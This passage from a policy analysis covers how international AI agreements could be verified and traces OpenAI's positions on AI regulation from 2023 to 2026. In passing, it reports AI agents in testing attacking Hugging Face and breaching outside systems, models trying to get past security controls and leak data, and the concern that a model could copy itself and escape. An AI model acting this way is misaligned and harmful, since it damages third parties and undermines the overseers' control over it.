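Altman's idea of shared standards depends on each country being able to check on the other. Researchers have mostly looked at computing power, because training a frontier model takes a lot of specialised hardware, which is hard to make and hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, reviewed ten ways of catching a country that trained a forbidden model or built a secret data centre. They ranged from satellite images and customs records to inspections and chips that report their own location.

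| What an agreement could cover | How an outsider could check it | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory and customs records, spot checks, location reports | Smuggle chips or make them in secret |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, inspections | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Large training runs | Chip logs, compared with the developer's records | Use chips nobody is tracking, or disguise training as ordinary use |
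| Test results | Inspectors repeat the tests on the same model | Show inspectors a different model, or one trained to do badly |

Rough arithmetic suggests that a large cluster of chips is harder to hide than a small one. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 100,000 of them about a month. With cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and a building like that is difficult to hide from a satellite. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months but would draw only 14 megawatts, and its building could pass for a factory. Newer chips are faster, so a developer that cheated would need fewer of them.

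An inspector can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by looking at them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and that developers keep a record of their training runs. An inspector could then pick some chips, retrieve their snapshots and check that the record accounts for them. A developer that hid a training run would risk an inspector finding a snapshot that the record didn't explain. The scheme works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are, but US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

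*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If one check failed, another might still catch the violation. But many of these tools did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat them. Governments could use satellites and inspections now, but relying on sealed monitoring devices would be risky.

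Other things are much harder to verify:

- **Better methods.** Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with an eighth of the computing, and stay below a fixed limit.
- **Copies.** A trained model is a computer file. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't be sure that nobody has kept a copy of a model on a few disks.
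- **Reinforcement learning.** A model that practises tasks spends most of its time producing answers, so to an outside monitor this kind of training can look like serving customers.
- **Internal use.** A company can put a model to work on its own research without releasing it. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, this may matter more than any release.

Altman's proposal for shared standards is easier to check than an agreement to slow down. Inspectors would need access to a Chinese company's model to confirm that the company had tested it properly, but they would need to know about nearly every large group of chips in China to confirm that nobody there had trained a forbidden model. Both agreements would require each government to let foreigners near its most valuable technology, so inspectors would need ways to check a model without learning how to copy it.

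An agreement without checks could be worse than a weak one. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Toda Peace Institute has called for a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI. The process would draw on decades of arms control, including methods that work between rivals who don't trust each other.

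### The Manchester Compact and Team Human

The British government hopes to start with principles. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

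The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to try. The topics also cover gaps in the accord, which doesn't require companies to disclose incidents to outsiders. But the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce what its members agree, and Trump rejects global rules, so a compact he would sign might be about as binding as the accord. Britain would have more influence if it had already passed its own law, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

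The Team Human campaign wants an international agreement to slow AI. Governments can endorse principles such as human oversight without delaying any model. To slow AI, they would have to agree on a limit, such as a cap on the computing used in one training run, and then admit inspectors and punish violations. Such an agreement would directly address the incentive to race, which the Compact's four topics mostly do not. It would also need verification tools that researchers have not finished building, and the support of a US president who sees no reason to do anything while his country leads.

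### Whether restraint would hand China the lead

The strongest objection to slowing down in the United States alone is that China might not follow. Supporters of pacing take this seriously. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for its use, and that they should not waste their advantage in computing power. If China took the lead, Americans would have given up the benefits of faster progress and still face the dangers of powerful AI, from models they had no control over.

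The effect of a slowdown depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and work at three-quarters of their usual speed for a year. They lose three months and are still five months ahead, even if Chinese companies don't slow down. A three-year slowdown at the same rate would put them a month behind. A lead therefore allows the United States a short slowdown, but not an indefinite one. If progress accelerates because AI helps develop its own successors, losing even three months could matter more than this example suggests.

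Slowing down might also slow China. Chinese developers learn from American models, including by training on their outputs, so they have less to copy if American companies release their models later. If a company spends the extra time on security, thieves are less likely to steal its model. Racing ahead with poor security could let China steal the most advanced American model.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that both countries stand to lose from an AI race, rather than one winning it. The argument is persuasive about accidents that cross borders, like the one involving the agent in a foreign power company, but less so about military uses, where one country's advantage can be the other's loss.

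Amodei wants to protect the American lead with export controls while the companies slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important factor that the United States can control. With fewer chips, Chinese companies would take longer to catch up. Amodei also wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, but the export controls make that harder. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Xi has little reason to accept inspections that would confirm China is behind and limits that would keep it there. The most obvious thing to offer him in return is access to chips, perhaps under inspection, but Amodei's policy rules that out.

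## How OpenAI has acted when rules were proposed

Altman has been asking governments to regulate AI since at least May 2023, and legislators have since written several specific bills. OpenAI's responses to those bills are a better guide than his words to how much "more" he would accept.

### A licence for powerful models

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. When a senator asked what rules he would write, he proposed a new agency to license AI projects above a set level of capability. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him as saying the agency could "take that license away" from a company that broke the rules. He also wanted independent audits, and safety standards that included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senator Richard Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that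 Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

Licensing is about the strictest form of regulation short of a ban, because a company can't legally go ahead without a licence. None of the laws OpenAI has backed since would give an agency the power to require one.

### The EU AI Act

Eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU AI Act, then a draft, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He took this back within two days. That June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The company had argued that its GPT-3 model was not itself high-risk, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

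The European Parliament's version left out the high-risk default and gave these models a shorter list of duties. OpenAI got what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is hard to judge. Its argument against the default was reasonable, since the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants. But that argument fits poorly with licensing, which would apply to a powerful model whatever people used it for.

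OpenAI has been more cooperative since the Act became law. In July 2025 it said it would sign the voluntary code of practice that Meta refused to sign. In May 2026 it published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with the code and with California's law (OpenAI, 2026).

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first major American test of Altman's position. It would have required safety checks and a shutdown mechanism for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was milder than Altman's proposal to the Senate in that it did not require a licence.

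OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, warned that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of the state. He wanted federal policy instead of "a patchwork of state laws", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. He also argued that the federal government was best placed to manage national security threats, such as biological weapons. He had a point, since California officials don't have the classified information needed to judge these threats.

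Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. OpenAI objected only to the rules being made by a state instead of the federal government, so it had no need to criticise the provisions. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so in practice OpenAI's preference meant no such rules for the time being. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's opposition, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

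Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* reported.

### Preemption and the 2025 testimony

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the new Trump administration to preempt state AI laws and suggested replacing them with a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Verge pointed out that federal law often overrides state law, but in this case there was effectively no federal law to do so. If the administration had agreed, companies would have escaped binding state rules without getting binding federal ones. The Senate voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws in July 2025.

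When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the published transcript (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

Lima-Strong summarised this as opposition to making developers "vet their systems before rolling them out". That is broader than what Altman said, because a company can test its own model without needing permission to release it. Cruz's question was also misleading, since the EU AI Act doesn't require companies to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

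A licensing agency is a form of prior approval, and Altman had recommended one two years earlier. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* described his answer as a "striking reversal". He could have accepted a light, well-run licence and rejected a heavy-handed one, but he didn't draw that distinction.

When Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient, he replied, "No, I think some policy is good". He added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk.

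His most revealing answer may have been about a much milder measure. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set AI standards. Executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later explained that he worried about officials setting standards too early, but didn't mind them adopting standards the industry had worked out.

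### The first fight over SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. That August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to align its rules with federal and international ones. He suggested that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

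OpenAI had signed such an agreement with a federal agency in 2024, so under Lehane's proposal it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new. The proposal also treated signing the EU code as equivalent to following it, although a company can sign the code and then break it.

That month, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group sponsoring SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded the group's private communications about the bill. Kwon replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, which had supported his side in court. Encode denied taking money from Musk. OpenAI's explanation may be true, but it doesn't explain why the company would need communications about a state bill.

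California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, ending what *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) called a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI then welcomed the law as a path towards harmony with federal rules. The company had won a partial concession, because the law lets California accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports.

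OpenAI responded similarly to New York's RAISE Act, expressing support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. By then Hochul had negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law.

### Two Illinois bills in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited when people could sue AI developers over catastrophic harm. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that the protection would cover companies that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company that had published these reports could therefore have been protected even if its carelessness caused the harm.

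OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The bill would have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law, which fits the company's preference for federal rules. Even so, OpenAI was willing to add another state law to the patchwork it warned against.

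OpenAI changed course within weeks. By mid-May it had disavowed the liability shield and, along with Anthropic, endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill requiring outside audits (Capitol Fax, *It’s just a bill*, 2026). Pritzker signed it in July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that OpenAI employees were disappointed by the company's support for SB 3444 and raised concerns with its global affairs team about some of its policy actions.

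### OpenAI's own federal plan

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is its most detailed legislative proposal. It would have Congress require:

- an evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release;
- annual outside audits of large frontier developers;
- reports of serious safety incidents;
- protection for whistleblowers.

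The company also reversed its position on liability, arguing that developers should not get "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". It now wanted Congress to override state frontier-safety laws once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, and no longer asked for preemption in exchange for a voluntary scheme.

The proposed evaluation is compulsory, but the Center's role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If the Center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a penalty. If the Center found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the company would have to publish the finding and its own response, but could still release the model. Under the approach Altman supported in 2023, an agency could have taken away the company's licence.

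The incident rule covered "critical safety incidents involving deployed models", so it did not apply when an agent in an internal test attacked Hugging Face that summer.

Lehane was still wary of the states six weeks later. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) set out a strategy called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress then adopts for the whole country. He warned against "policy creep" and thought states should not "conduct highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". He called many provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft "thoughtful and worthy of support" but stopped short of endorsing the bill.

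### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI asked California in late August to strengthen SB 53, the law it had resisted a year earlier. The company wanted developers to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to get past security controls and leak other organisations' confidential data (김, 2026, *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin (2026) connected the request to the attack in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI made the request about ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left little time to pass an amendment in 2026.

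OpenAI also asked for a law requiring prompt written warnings to victims when a model under development breaks into their systems. Neither the accord nor the FRONTIER Act includes this requirement. Such a law would have required a prompt warning about the Medicare breach, which Australia learned of only in September. If OpenAI already knew about the breach when it wrote to California, it wasn't following the rule it was asking for.

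On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national regulation and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane wrote that AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Brockman signed a voluntary commitment 20 days later. Altman's statement to Vanity Fair that the country would need more "over time" was therefore weaker than his company's published position.

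Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

- SB 813, on independent safety assessments;
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors;
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots;
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before, and Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". SB 813, which OpenAI endorsed, sets up the kind of technical assessment that Lehane in July had wanted to leave to federal experts. He still preferred a federal system but now thought California should go ahead without one.

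Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to CIO Dive, so OpenAI's support came too late to help either bill pass the legislature. At most, it made Newsom's decision a little easier.

### The Brockmans' donations

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited by The Straits Times. They gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC focused on AI. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

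Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the super PAC Leading the Future when it launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the group planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. The group and an affiliate ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Transformer reported that it also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. About a third of that came from the Brockmans.

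When Brockman announced that the couple had begun making political contributions, he wrote that the country must "work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs", as Business Insider (2026) reported. He wanted AI to be developed responsibly and the United States to stay competitive.

These were personal gifts and are not evidence of Altman's views. OpenAI (2026) said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group speaks for the company.

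Critics think OpenAI is closer to Leading the Future than this suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane gave advice when the group's founders were setting it up, but says he has no current role. Transformer also quoted a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's affiliate Build American AI, wrote that four entities funded his work and "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, but people inside the network evidently didn't always distinguish between the two.

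The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of lying about its part in creating the super PAC. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that OpenAI's statement of 1 June did not mention Lehane's early advice, which readers would have wanted to know about.

Some of OpenAI's staff are uneasy too. Transformer reported that employees pressed the company to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future at a tense meeting with Lehane in May. Fearn reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that backs candidates who favour stricter safety rules.

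The donations can discourage legislation even though they are formally separate from OpenAI. OpenAI says it supports the RAISE Act, but a group that its president helps fund spent millions opposing the act's sponsor. A state legislator deciding whether to write the next AI bill could easily give more weight to the spending than to OpenAI's disclaimer.

### Two explanations of the record

Critics think OpenAI supports rules in general but resists specific ones when they are proposed. Its defenders can reply that it has consistently wanted one federal standard, and that its views have changed as models have become more capable.

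| Episode | Resists particular rules | Wants one federal standard | Views changed with capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed SB 1047, August 2024 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Sought preemption with a voluntary federal scheme, March 2025 | Fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
| Called prior approval "disastrous", May 2025 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Sought an easier way to comply with SB 53, August 2025 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
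| Backed the Illinois liability shield, April 2026 | Fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
| Endorsed SB 315, May 2026 | Does not fit | Partly fits | Fits |
| Published its federal plan, June 2026 | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
| Asked for a stronger SB 53, August 2026 | Does not fit | Partly fits | Fits |
| Endorsed four California bills, September 2026 | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits |

The May 2025 testimony is the hardest episode for OpenAI's defenders to explain. Cruz asked about a national rule, so a dislike of differing state laws can't explain Altman's answer. Growing capabilities can't explain it either, because models were much stronger in 2025 than in 2023, yet Altman had become less willing to require approval. Between the two hearings, a new president who opposed regulation had taken office. Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford,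 who contrasted the hearings and asked, "What changed?" Altman's explanation that he had learned how badly regulation can go wrong may be sincere, but it came at a convenient time.

SB 315 is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI endorsed it before the legislature passed it, and the bill included the outside audits that New York had dropped after industry lobbying. The August request is also hard to dismiss, since it would have added duties for OpenAI itself. Altman said in early September that working closely with governments would matter more as capabilities advance, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

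More than capabilities changed in 2026, however. OpenAI's staff were complaining, its agent had attacked another company, and three states had passed frontier laws that it would have to obey anyway. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted, and investors tend to like predictable rules. A company that cared only about its reputation might have made many of the same changes.

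Some people suspect that OpenAI wants rules because they would hamper its competitors. According to ABC News, Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) also thought preventing harm was only part of OpenAI's reason for supporting a tougher SB 53. Lehane answers that the rules should cover only a "handful" of well-funded laboratories. That would spare start-ups, though a new company would face the extra costs just as it caught up with OpenAI.

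Support for a strong federal bill would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than another state endorsement, because the company could not object that the rules came from the wrong level of government. In his September post, Lehane endorsed four state bills by number but no federal one, although the FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July. That bill contains the audits and preemption that OpenAI wants. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, a power that OpenAI's June plan gave no one.
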